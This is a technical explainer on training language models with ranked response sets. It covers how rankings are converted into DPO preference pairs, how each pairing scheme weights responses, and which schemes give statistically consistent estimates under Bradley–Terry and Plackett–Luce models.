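# Training language models on ranked sets of responses: how rankings become preference pairs and how the pairs are weighted

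## Preference pairs, rankings and the models that connect them

Preference optimisation is a stage of training in which a language model learns from comparisons between responses rather than from one correct answer per prompt. It normally follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to reproduce example answers. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one.

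Developers often generate several responses to a prompt and have a judge rank or score the whole set, rather than collecting these pairs one at a time. The judge can be a person, a trained scoring model, another language model or an automatic checker. Much of this work builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which in its standard form trains on pairs, so developers must first convert the ranking into pairs. They can do this in more than one way.

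### Why comparisons

Many tasks have no single right answer to imitate. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model, justifies preference learning on the grounds that one reference response to an open-ended writing task is rarely the unique best. It reports that preference learning helped most on tasks where a reader can tell better from worse but cannot list in advance what a good answer contains.

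The other usual argument for comparisons is that they take less effort to collect, but papers disagree about whether they take less effort than ratings. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), they are also easier than ratings, because putting a number on quality takes more mental effort than comparing two examples. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) says instead that comparisons take more effort and that ratings scale. Both are probably right about different kinds of effort, since a comparison requires reading two responses and a rating requires deciding what a score such as 7 means. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) adds that comparisons carry little information and,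 on the evidence it cites, do not make annotators agree with each other more than ratings do.

A bare comparison also omits how much better the preferred response is. Suppose policy A is slightly better than policy B on most prompts but much worse on the rest. Comparisons will favour A even if B is better on average, a problem that *Open Problems* describes as learning a high median instead of a high mean. Most developers accept this loss of information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the common practice as binarising, where annotators or models supply graded scores but the training data keeps only which response won.

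### Where ranked responses come from

The responses may all come from the model being trained, so that training uses outputs the model actually produces. For LLM-jp-4, a Japanese and English model, the developers sampled four responses per prompt from their own fine-tuned model (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026).

The responses in a set may also come from several models. For each of about 64,000 instructions in *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew four models at random from a pool of 17. They wanted the responses to differ in quality without style being a guide to quality. If every response in one model family's style were good, a model trained on the data could learn only the style, so they included both strong and weak members of the same family in the pool.

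People were the original judges. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which made collecting comparisons faster. A single human judgment is noisy, however. Those labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and in the earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers, who had written the instructions themselves, agreed with one another on only about 60% of four-way comparisons.

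Cheaper judges have since taken over much of the work:

- A reward model is a neural network, usually trained on earlier comparisons, that outputs one number for a response. The Index SLM developers used their own to score the writing samples that they then paired.
- A language-model judge is a general model with a grading prompt. For most LLM-jp-4 data, such a judge gave each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10.
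- An automatic checker runs code or compares a final answer with a known solution. The pair then consists of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem.

Whether the judge scores responses together or separately may also matter. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 score all four responses in one prompt, on four aspects, so that it would apply one standard to all of them. They also trained a reward model on overall scores that GPT-4 had given to each response separately. This model predicted human preferences less well than the one trained on the joint scores on one of four test sets (62.0% against 65.2%), and about as well on the other three. Because the scoring methods differed in both joint scoring and the use of aspects, the comparison cannot show which of them helped.

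### Orders, ties, gaps and confidence

In the running example, a judge scores four responses to the same prompt: W gets 0.9, X gets 0.8, Y gets 0.3 and Z gets 0.2. The scores rank the responses W, X, Y, Z from highest to lowest. This ranking is a total order, meaning that it orders every pair of responses and has no ties.

Other judges produce only a partial order, which leaves some pairs of responses unranked. If a test suite passes W and X and fails Y and Z, four comparisons follow (W and X each beat Y and Z), but nothing ranks W against X or Y against Z. A partial order also arises when quality has several aspects, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and there is no rule for trading them off when one response is more truthful and the other more helpful. Cui and colleagues avoid this by averaging each response's aspect scores into a single number, so any two responses are either ranked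 or tied.

A tie is a judgment that two responses are equally good, which is different from having no judgment. Coarse scales produce many ties. The LLM-jp-4 developers, working with four responses scored in whole numbers from 1 to 10, picked at random when several responses shared the top or bottom score.

Each pair also has two quantities that are easy to confuse. The score gap is the difference between the judge's scores for the two responses. Judge confidence is the probability the judge gives that its verdict is right.

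When two proofs are identical except that one contains a step a proof checker has shown to be wrong, the gap in overall quality may be small, but it is almost certain which proof is better. A language-model judge, on the other hand, may give two essays a 9 and a 3, then reverse itself when the essays swap places in the prompt. That gap is large, but it is very weak evidence of which essay is better.

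*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) measured something close to confidence without using scores. A judge compared each of 382 pairs twice, and the team kept only the 307 pairs on which both verdicts agreed. Agreement shows that a verdict is stable, but the judge can be consistently wrong. The strength of a preference has to be measured separately. *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews several ways to do this, including a slider from −1 to 1 on which the annotator marks the strength of the preference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also separates methods that respond to the size of a difference from methods that handle noisy labels.

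In practice, the gap between two responses and the judge's confidence tend to rise together, which is why people conflate them. When Rafailov and colleagues asked volunteers to compare summaries from two systems of similar quality, they agreed with each other 65% of the time. When one system was much worse, agreement rose to 87%. Those figures are for pairs of systems, not individual pairs of responses. They make the gap a plausible stand-in for confidence when the judge is a person reading prose, but they aren't evidence about the proof checker.

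### The Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models

To learn from verdicts, a training method needs some assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Each response $i$ has a hidden utility $u_i$, and the chance that it beats response $j$ is the logistic function of the difference in their utilities:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i} + e^{u_j}} = \sigma(u_i - u_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

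The probability that $i$ wins is 0.5 when the utilities are equal, 0.73 when $i$'s utility is higher by 1, and 0.95 when it is higher by 3. The utility difference is the log of the odds that $i$ wins. Adding the same constant to every utility leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between utilities are meaningful.

The model uses the utility difference to represent both the size of a quality gap and the certainty of the verdict. A small difference always means an uncertain verdict, so the model can fit the verified proof error, where the quality gap is small but the verdict is certain, only by giving it a large utility difference. Because utility differences determine the chance of winning, a judge's scores are not utilities. If the scores of W and Z were read as utilities, W would have a 67% chance of winning ($\sigma(0.7)$). If the judge had scored the same responses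 on a scale of 0 to 100, the scores would be 90 and 20, and the change of units alone would raise that chance to almost exactly 1.

For whole rankings the counterpart is the Plackett–Luce model. A ranking arises by repeatedly picking the best remaining response, each with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. If the responses carry the numbers 1 to $K$ in ranked order, then

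$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{u_j}}$$

If we use the running example's scores as utilities, W comes first with probability 0.34, X is picked next with probability 0.46, and Y beats Z with probability 0.52. The probability of the whole ranking is the product, about 0.083. A random ordering would produce this ranking one time in 24, or with probability 0.042, so with scores on this scale, the judge's order is only about twice as likely as it would be by chance.

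For two responses, the product has two factors. The last factor is always 1, because only one response remains to pick, so the product equals $e^{u_1}/(e^{u_1}+e^{u_2})$, the Bradley–Terry formula.

The two models also agree inside longer rankings. Take three responses A, B and C, and write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the exponentials of their utilities. A ends up above B either because A comes first, or because C comes first and A then beats B:

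$$\frac{a}{a+b+c} + \frac{c}{a+b+c}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

C no longer appears in the result. The same holds for any number of responses, so under Plackett–Luce each pair in a ranking, taken alone, follows Bradley–Terry. But the pairs are not independent, because a ranking that places W above X and X above Y must also place W above Y.

### The DPO loss

Before DPO, the standard route was to fit a reward model to the pairs and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-reward responses. A penalty kept it close to a reference model, usually a frozen copy from the start of this stage. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward model can drop out. For any reward $r$, the best model under that penalty has a known form:

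$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z$ is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. It cancels because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards.

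What remains is the implicit score of a response, with $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training:

$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less. The DPO loss for one pair is the negative log of the Bradley–Terry probability that the chosen response wins, with implicit scores as utilities:

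$$L = -\log \sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})$$

In each training step, the program runs both responses through the model in training and the reference model, adds up the log-probabilities of their tokens, and computes the two implicit scores. It then adjusts the model's weights to raise the log-probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. The adjustment is scaled by $\sigma(s_{\text{rejected}} - s_{\text{chosen}})$, the probability the model currently assigns to the rejected response being preferred. At the start, the model equals the reference, so both scores are zero and the factor is 0.5. The factor is 0.12 when the chosen response leads by 2 and 0.88 when it trails by 2, so pairs that the model already orders correctly contribute little.

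This factor seems to matter. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a method that raises one probability and lowers the other without this factor. The resulting model wrote long strings of one repeated word when summarizing Reddit posts.

With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, a lead of 2 requires the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's to grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Spread over 400 tokens, that is only 0.05 per token in log-probability. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. Liu and colleagues list a variant, Cal-DPO, which adds a term to prevent this.

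### Six pairs, two questions

The judge's numbers appear nowhere in the DPO loss. It needs to know which response is chosen and which is rejected, and that is all. The running example offers six such pairs:

| Chosen, rejected | Score gap | Chance of winning if scores were utilities |
|---|---|---|
| W, X | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| W, Y | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| W, Z | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| X, Y | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| X, Z | 0.6 | 0.65 |
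| Y, Z | 0.1 | 0.52 |

Practice varies on which of the six pairs to train on. In an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions per prompt and used all six pairs. The LLM-jp-4 developers would keep only the pair of W and Z, and only if the gap between them was large enough. When people judge the pairs, the pairs must be chosen before any scores exist, and each judgment costs money. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) addresses this problem.

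Plain DPO starts with the same factor of 0.5 for W against X as for W against Z, even though the judge's score gap is seven times larger for W against Z. Scaling each pair's update by its gap would leave W against X with very little influence. That is sensible if the judge would have put X first when scoring the responses again. But if W and X are the two proofs, and the tenth of a point between them reflects the verified error, scaling would reduce the influence of the most reliable of the six comparisons.

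## Four ways to turn a ranking into pairs, and what each does to each response

A developer who has the ranking W, X, Y, Z can train on all six pairs or on some of them. The table lists four common schemes, with the chosen response first in each pair.

| Scheme | Pairs from W, X, Y, Z | Pairs from K responses | For K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | W–X, W–Y, W–Z, X–Y, X–Z, Y–Z | K(K−1)/2 | 36 |
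| Best-against-rest | W–X, W–Y, W–Z | K−1 | 8 |
| Adjacent pairs | W–X, X–Y, Y–Z | K−1 | 8 |
| Best–worst | W–Z | 1 | 1 |

Papers use different names for these schemes. *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) calls the best–worst scheme "Single Pair" and best-against-rest "BPR", after Bayesian Personalized Ranking, a method from recommender systems. *TPO* (Liao, Chu and Wang, 2024) calls best-against-rest DPO* and adjacent pairs DPO+.

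With all pairs, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of K, which becomes an obstacle when the list is long. *g-DPO* (2025) applies DPO to protein language models, which generate amino-acid sequences. A developer of such a model may have a large pool of sequences with one score each, and a thousand of them would give 499,500 pairs.

With a handful of responses per prompt, extra pairs add almost no training time. Running each response through the model takes most of the compute in a training step, but a program can do that once per response and reuse the implicit score in every pair. Zhao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on eight responses per prompt. Training took 12 hours 38 minutes with all 28 pairs per prompt and 12 hours 42 minutes with the seven best-against-rest pairs. The best–worst scheme took 3 hours 28 minutes because it needs only two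 of the eight responses. A developer who writes out all 28 pairs as separate training examples loses this saving, since the model then processes 56 responses per prompt rather than eight.

DPO trains only on the pairs, so the choice of scheme also determines which changes in the judge's ranking affect the model. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) points out that two scoring rules can agree on the top responses and still produce different training data if the scheme uses lower ranks. If a second judge swaps Y and Z, best-against-rest still gives the same three pairs. The best–worst scheme now pairs W with Y instead of Z, so its only pair for this prompt changes. Two of the three adjacent pairs change, as does one of the six pairs in the all-pairs scheme.

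### The push at the first training step

At the first training step, every implicit score is zero, so every pair has the same gradient factor of 0.5. Each pair pushes its chosen response up and its rejected response down by the same amount, and these pushes add if all the pairs from a prompt are in one batch. In units of one pair's push, the total push on a response is the number of pairs in which it is chosen minus the number in which it is rejected. When all possible pairs of the $K$ responses are used, the response at rank $k$ is chosen in $K-k$ pairs and rejected in $k-1$, so its total push is $K+1-2k$.

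| Scheme | W (0.9) | X (0.8) | Y (0.3) | Z (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| Best-against-rest | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Adjacent pairs | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Best–worst | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Adjacent pairs and the best–worst pair have identical first steps, even though one scheme uses four responses and the other only two. X loses to W and beats Y, so its two pushes cancel, and the same happens to Y. The algebra shows why this holds for a list of any length. Near zero, a pair's loss is approximately $\log 2$ minus half the chosen response's lead, and the leads of adjacent pairs add up to the lead of the first response over the last:

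$$(s_W - s_X) + (s_X - s_Y) + (s_Y - s_Z) = s_W - s_Z$$

All pairs is the only one of the four schemes whose first step separates all four responses. It spaces them evenly, two units apart, even though the judge gave W and X similar scores and X and Y very different ones. The scheme uses only the order of the responses unless the developer also weights the pairs by score gap.

Each push acts on every token of its response, so an opening that several responses share receives the sum of their pushes. The pushes in each row sum to zero, so if all four responses open with the same sentence, training pushes that sentence neither up nor down. If only W and X share the opening, it gets +4 under all pairs, +2 under best-against-rest and +1 under the other two.

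A response's probability can change even when the loss doesn't push on it directly, because all the responses depend on the same model weights. An update that raises W will usually move X too, especially if the two are similar. A zero in the table therefore means only that the loss applies no direct push to that response. Even the chosen response can become less probable under DPO. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a language model trained with preference data, warns that this happens particularly when the two responses in a pair differ very little. It describes a variant called DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty whenever the chosen response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model.

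The calculation is exact only for the first batch. Training on earlier prompts changes the model, so the responses to a later prompt may start with implicit scores some way from zero. As long as those scores are small, the table is still a good guide to what each scheme does to a prompt the model has not trained on.

### Why best-against-rest pushes down a good response

Under best-against-rest, X appears in only one pair, as the rejected response. Its push is −1, the same as Z's, even though X scored 0.8 and Z scored 0.2. The difference between best-against-rest and all pairs grows with longer lists. With nine responses, the runner-up gets +6 under all pairs and −1 under best-against-rest.

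The problem persists throughout training because the best-against-rest loss would be exactly the same if X and Z swapped places, so nothing in it favours X over Z. All pairs and adjacent pairs also set X directly below W, but they include at least one pair in which X is the preferred response. Best–worst leaves X out.

How much this matters depends on what the model would otherwise have written. If the developer cares only about the best response, moving probability from X to W is a small improvement. But the model's typical answer to this prompt might score 0.5, and lowering the probability of X also lowers the probability of similar answers, which are better than typical. Zhao and colleagues raise this concern about any pair of good responses, arguing that treating one as a negative example can make the model's outputs worse. However, they found no significant difference between best-against-rest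 and all pairs in their own benchmarks, so the harm is plausible but those results don't demonstrate it.

Many developers build datasets by keeping the top-scoring response and picking one of the others at random as the rejected one. Zhao and colleagues point out that the expected loss is then the same as for best-against-rest, averaged over its pairs. This method therefore also pushes down good responses. In the running example, X would be the rejected response one time in three.

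### How adjacent and best–worst pairs diverge

Adjacent pairs and the best–worst pair start to have different effects at the second step. Suppose each response's implicit score moves only in response to its own push, and the first step has moved the scores to +1 for W, 0 for X and Y, and −1 for Z.

Under the best–worst scheme, W now leads Z by 2. The gradient factor for that pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, and X and Y still receive nothing. Under adjacent pairs, W leads X by only 1 and Y leads Z by 1, so those two factors have dropped to 0.27. X and Y are still level, so their pair keeps its full factor of 0.5. X therefore gains more from beating Y than it loses from being below W. In the same units as before, the pushes at the second step are:

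| Scheme | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent pairs | +0.54 | +0.46 | −0.46 | −0.54 |
| Best–worst | +0.24 | 0 | 0 | −0.24 |

From here on, training on adjacent pairs separates X from Y and gradually reproduces the whole ranking. The best–worst loss leaves out X and Y, so their scores change only as a side effect of training on W and Z.

Adjacent pairs also push the top and bottom responses further apart than the best–worst pair does. Suppose training continues until every pair in the data has a lead of 2. With the best–worst pair, W is then 2 above Z. With adjacent pairs, the three leads add up and W is 6 above Z, which requires a much larger departure from the reference model. With nine responses, the top one would be 16 above the bottom one.

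Both sets of calculations assume that all of a prompt's pairs are in the same batch. If a program shuffles adjacent pairs across the dataset, training pushes X down at the step that contains W–X and up at a later step that contains X–Y. The two changes roughly cancel, but the model has trained on X twice.

### One prompt, one unit of training

Repeated training on the same response caused problems in an early and influential use of ranked data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI's researchers trained on their labelers' rankings. Each ranking of four to nine responses gave six to 36 comparisons before the researchers dropped ties.

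Shuffling all the comparisons into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, fitting the training comparisons at the expense of accuracy on new ones. The paper's explanation is that when each comparison is a separate data point, a response can contribute to up to K−1 separate updates. The model already tended to overfit when trained on the same data more than once, and the shuffled dataset repeated responses within a single pass.

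The researchers' fix was to treat all the comparisons from one prompt as a single batch element. A batch had 64 prompts and could contain up to 2,304 comparisons. The reward model scored each response once, the program computed the loss for every pair from those scores, and it divided the total by the number of pairs:

$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{i \succ j} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward model's score for response $i$, and the sum covers every pair in which $i$ ranks above $j$. According to the paper, the change stopped the overfitting, greatly improved validation accuracy, and saved computation. This evidence comes from a 2022 reward model, and a language model trained with DPO may overfit to a different degree. But the reasons for grouping the pairs come from the structure of the data, which is the same in both cases.

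One of those reasons is that pairs sharing a response are not independent examples. If the judge overrates Z for its length and gives it 0.95, Z moves to the top of the ranking and all three of its pairs flip. With nine responses, the same mistake could reverse eight pairs. The pairs also contain less information than their number suggests. Six independent comparisons could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those are possible rankings of four responses. For nine responses, the 36 comparisons could come out in about 69 billion ways, but there are only 362,880 rankings. A thousand pairs from 28 prompts are therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand pairs from a thousand prompts.

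Developers should also put all the pairs from one prompt in either the training set or the validation set. Otherwise the validation set will contain responses the model has already trained on, and the model's accuracy will look better than it is. OpenAI's researchers went further and split their data by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in both sets.

The other reason is to balance the prompts, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives as a purpose of the division in the formula. Without the division, a prompt with nine ranked responses contributes six times as many loss terms as a prompt with four, and its total upward push at the first step is five times as large (20 units against 4). After the division, the two totals are close, at 0.56 and 0.67.

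Equal weight per prompt is a sensible convention, but a ranking of nine responses contains about four times as many bits as a ranking of four, measured by the number of possible orders. Weighting by the number of raw pairs therefore overstates the value of the longer ranking, while weighting prompts equally understates it. Noise in the judge's ranking would shrink the difference in information, since some of the extra bits are errors.

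Normalisation changes the comparison between schemes too. Zhao and colleagues divide each loss by its own number of pairs, and doing the same for adjacent pairs gives these first-step pushes:

| Scheme, averaged over its pairs | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +0.50 | +0.17 | −0.17 | −0.50 |
| Best-against-rest | +1.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Adjacent pairs | +0.33 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
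| Best–worst | +1.00 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |

Once the sums are divided by the number of pairs, W gets twice as much push from best-against-rest as from all pairs, though the raw sums were equal. Adjacent pairs start at a third of the strength of the best–worst pair, or an eighth with nine responses, because their pushes mostly cancel but every pair still counts in the division. Switching schemes at the same learning rate may therefore change the size of the updates as well as their direction. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale updates according to the size of recent gradients, remove much of this difference when every prompt has the same number of responses, but they don't correct an imbalance between prompts in the same batch.

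### RRHF: all pairs without a reference model

The OpenAI team applied all pairs to a reward model. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, applied them to the language model directly, shortly before DPO appeared. Their method scores a response by its average log-probability per token under the model in training, which I will write here as $p$. Each pair then contributes

$$\max(0,\; p_{\text{worse}} - p_{\text{better}})$$

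and the total loss adds an ordinary fine-tuning term that raises the probability of the top-ranked response.

This method has no reference model, so the scores do not start at zero, and the first pushes depend on how the model already orders the responses. Only pairs in the wrong order contribute, and each contributes a full push. Suppose the model gives Z the highest probability per token, followed by X, W and Y. Four pairs are in the wrong order (W–X, W–Z, X–Z and Y–Z), and the pushes are +2 for W, 0 for X, +1 for Y and −3 for Z. Y is a poor response, and all-pairs DPO would start by pushing it down, but this method pushes it up because the model had placed it below Z, which is worse.

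Once all six pairs are in the right order, the ranking term is zero, however small the leads, and only the fine-tuning term remains. Yuan and colleagues built on an earlier summarisation method that required a larger lead when two responses were further apart in the ranking. They dropped that requirement because their results were good without it and tuning the required leads took time.

Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, using dialogue prompts with six responses each, ranked by a reward model. The average reward of the model's answers rose from −1.18 to −1.03, level with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI had used. When they removed the ranking term and kept only fine-tuning on the best response, the average was −1.14, so most of the gain came from the comparisons. The same reward model also scored the results, which favours any method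 trained on its scores. But human annotators also rated RRHF and PPO about equal, preferring RRHF's answers 27% of the time and PPO's 25%, and judging the rest to be ties.

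## Which pairs represent a ranking without bias

The four schemes also differ in how accurately their pairs describe the judge's preferences. Suppose the judge's rankings come from a Plackett–Luce model with fixed utilities, and a developer fits a Bradley–Terry model to the extracted pairs. A scheme is consistent if the fitted utilities converge to the true ones as the number of rankings grows. If a scheme is inconsistent, some error remains no matter how many rankings the developer collects.

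Statisticians studied this problem before it came up for language models. They use the term rank-breaking for extracting pairwise comparisons from a ranking and treating them as independent. In *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, Khetan and Oh (2016) describe it as a common shortcut for combining many people's preferences when fitting the full model would take too long. They warn that carelessly choosing or weighting the pairs makes the estimates inconsistent.

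### The consistency condition

Azari Soufiani and colleagues determined exactly which choices of pairs can give consistent estimates, and Khetan and Oh restate their condition. If a scheme compares one position in the ranking with any lower position, it must compare that position with every lower one. Giving equal weight to all comparisons that share an upper position is then enough for consistency.

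For four responses, the six pairs fall into three groups: first place against the three below it, second place against the two below it, and third place against fourth. To represent the ranking without bias, a scheme must include all of a group's pairs or none of them. The all-pairs scheme includes all three groups and the best-against-rest scheme includes only the first, so both are unbiased. The best–worst scheme is biased because it includes only one of the first group's three pairs. The adjacent-pairs scheme is also biased, because it omits two pairs from the first group and one from the second.

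Only seven of the 63 ways to pick at least one of the six pairs meet the condition. Comparing the last response with each of the others does not meet it, even though this seems to mirror comparing the best with the rest, because the Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking from the top down. The groups can have different weights, which affects how accurate the fit is for a given amount of data but not whether it is consistent.

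The condition works because each step of the Plackett–Luce process follows Bradley–Terry odds. When the judge picks one of the remaining responses, the odds that it picks $i$ rather than $j$ are $e^{u_i - u_j}$ for any two of them. A scheme that pairs the picked response with everything left over counts a win for $i$ over $j$ whenever the judge picks $i$, and a win for $j$ over $i$ whenever it picks $j$, so its counts have the same odds. A scheme that keeps only some of the pairs counts a win only if the loser later lands in a particular position. This skews the counts, because where the loser lands depends on its own utility.

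The condition given here is for total orders. When a ranking leaves some responses unordered, using every available comparison can still give the wrong utilities.

### A worked example with three responses

Let responses A, B and C have utilities 1, 0 and −1. The true log-odds that A beats C is 2, which is a probability of 88%. The Plackett–Luce model gives the six possible rankings these probabilities:

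| Ranking | Probability | Where A and C are |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 | At the two ends |
| A, C, B | 0.179 | Neighbours |
| B, A, C | 0.216 | Neighbours |
| B, C, A | 0.029 | Neighbours |
| C, A, B | 0.066 | Neighbours |
| C, B, A | 0.024 | At the two ends |

A finishes above C in the first three rankings, with total probability 0.881, and below it in the other three, with total probability 0.119. The log of the ratio of these two probabilities is 2, so counting every ranking gives the right answer.

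The best–worst scheme compares A with C only when they are at the two ends, so it uses only the first and last rankings. Their probabilities are 0.486 and 0.024, and the log of their ratio is 3.0. The adjacent-pairs scheme uses the other four rankings, in which A wins with probability 0.394 and loses with probability 0.095, giving a log ratio of about 1.42. These log ratios correspond to a 95% chance that A beats C under the best–worst scheme and an 81% chance under the adjacent-pairs scheme.

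Both errors come from the same selection effect. Whether a scheme counts a ranking depends on where A and C finished, and this is related to which of them won:

| Scheme | Share of A's wins over C counted | Share of C's wins over A counted | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100% | 100% | 2.00 |
| Best-against-rest | 76% | 76% | 2.00 |
| Best–worst | 55% | 20% | 3.00 |
| Adjacent pairs | 45% | 80% | 1.42 |

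Best-against-rest discards about a quarter of the evidence, but it discards the same share on both sides. Best–worst discards most of the upsets. For C to finish first and A last, A must also lose to B, which happens only 27% of the time once C is out of the way. For A to finish first and C last, C must lose to B, which happens 73% of the time. The ratio of those two chances is exactly $e$, so it adds 1 to the log-odds:

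$$\frac{P(A,B,C)}{P(C,B,A)} = \frac{e^{1}}{e^{-1}} \times \frac{0.731}{0.269} = e^{3}$$

In a ranking of three responses, A and C are either first and last or next to each other. The adjacent scheme therefore uses the A–C pair in exactly the rankings where the best–worst scheme leaves it out, including most of the upsets, and its error has the opposite sign.

Fitting utilities to all the best–worst pairs puts A 1.81 above B and B 1.19 above C, when both gaps should be 1. These utilities fit the best–worst counts perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the error. No set of utilities fits the adjacent counts exactly, because they put A 0.83 above B and B 0.93 above C, but A only 1.42 above C instead of 1.76. The best-fitting utilities have gaps of 0.76 and 0.84, which puts A 1.60 above C. Both schemes still put the three responses in the right order.

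### Why ignoring the dependence does little harm

Using all pairs gives consistent estimates even though it treats dependent comparisons as independent. *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) explains why in terms of ranks. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all pairs chooses utilities that make each response's expected rank equal its average rank in the data. In the example, the average ranks approach 1.39 for A, 2.00 for B and 2.61 for C, and only utilities spaced 1 apart reproduce them.

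A response's rank is one plus the number of responses that beat it. Its expected rank is therefore one plus the sum of the probabilities that each other response beats it, even if those events aren't independent. Under the Plackett–Luce model, each of these probabilities follows the Bradley–Terry model, so the fitted utilities approach the true ones.

The dependence does affect precision. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared two ways of learning a reward from rankings of K responses. One maximises the Plackett–Luce probability of each whole ranking, and the other trains on all pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. They proved that both converge to the true reward, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rankings. With enough data, the whole-ranking method has the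 smaller variance.

The proof shows which method is better, and the standard large-sample formulas show by how much in the three-response example. To estimate the difference between A and C with a given precision, all pairs needs about 5% more rankings than the whole-ranking method. Best-against-rest needs a little over twice as many, because it ignores the order of the two lower-ranked responses. In Han and Xu's simulations, the standard deviation for all pairs was also only slightly larger than for the whole-ranking method. They recommend all pairs when someone needs error bars, because calculating them takes on the order of K(K−1) operations per ranking, compared with K! for the whole-ranking method. With eight items, the whole-ranking method takes about 720 times as many operations.

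These results need care when applied to language-model responses. In the classical problem, the same items appear in many rankings, like horses that run in many races. A sampled response usually appears in only one ranking, so we can't estimate its utility by counting its wins. Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response, so rankings of different responses all help estimate the same weights. This is roughly the situation when a developer retrains only the last layer of a network. In practice, reward models and DPO policies adjust many more parameters, and the theory covers them less well.

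### What the fit recovers when the judge is not Plackett–Luce

Judges need not follow the model at all. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the pairs themselves and work out what a Bradley–Terry fit extracts from them. Any collection of pairs has some win rate for each two responses. If those rates fit a Bradley–Terry model, a flexible enough reward model will recover them. If they do not, the fit is a compromise that minimises the average mismatch, where each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears. (The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.)

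A simulation tested this by distorting the win rates so that no Bradley–Terry model could match them. With 131,072 training pairs, the average error in the predicted win rates was 0.028 for undistorted data and 0.066 for distorted data. The error for distorted data was falling only slowly as the number of pairs grew.

Drawing the chosen and rejected responses independently for each prompt, for example from a strong generator and a weak one, guarantees a good fit. A response's fitted score is then the log of the ratio of its probability of being drawn as the chosen response to its probability of being drawn as the rejected one. Taking the best and worst responses from the same set breaks this independence, because both depend on the same candidates.

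*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), by the same team, applies this to the way many developers build their data. A model generates N responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and a second response serves as the rejected one. The analysis assumes the judge makes no mistakes, so utilities can't be estimated from how often a worse response beats a better one, and something else must determine the size of the fitted margins.

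It comes from N. In the simplest version, the rejected response is a fresh sample from the same model. If no single response is very likely, the formula that Pukdee and colleagues derive reduces to

$$r(y) = (N-1)\,\log F(y) + \text{constant}$$

where $F(y)$ is the fraction of the model's responses that score no higher than $y$. Take a response at the 90th percentile and another at the median. The fitted reward separates them by 0.59 when N is 2, by 1.8 when N is 4 and by 8.8 when N is 16. The judge did not change, and neither did the responses. If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate set of N, the separation at N = 4 is already 6.6.

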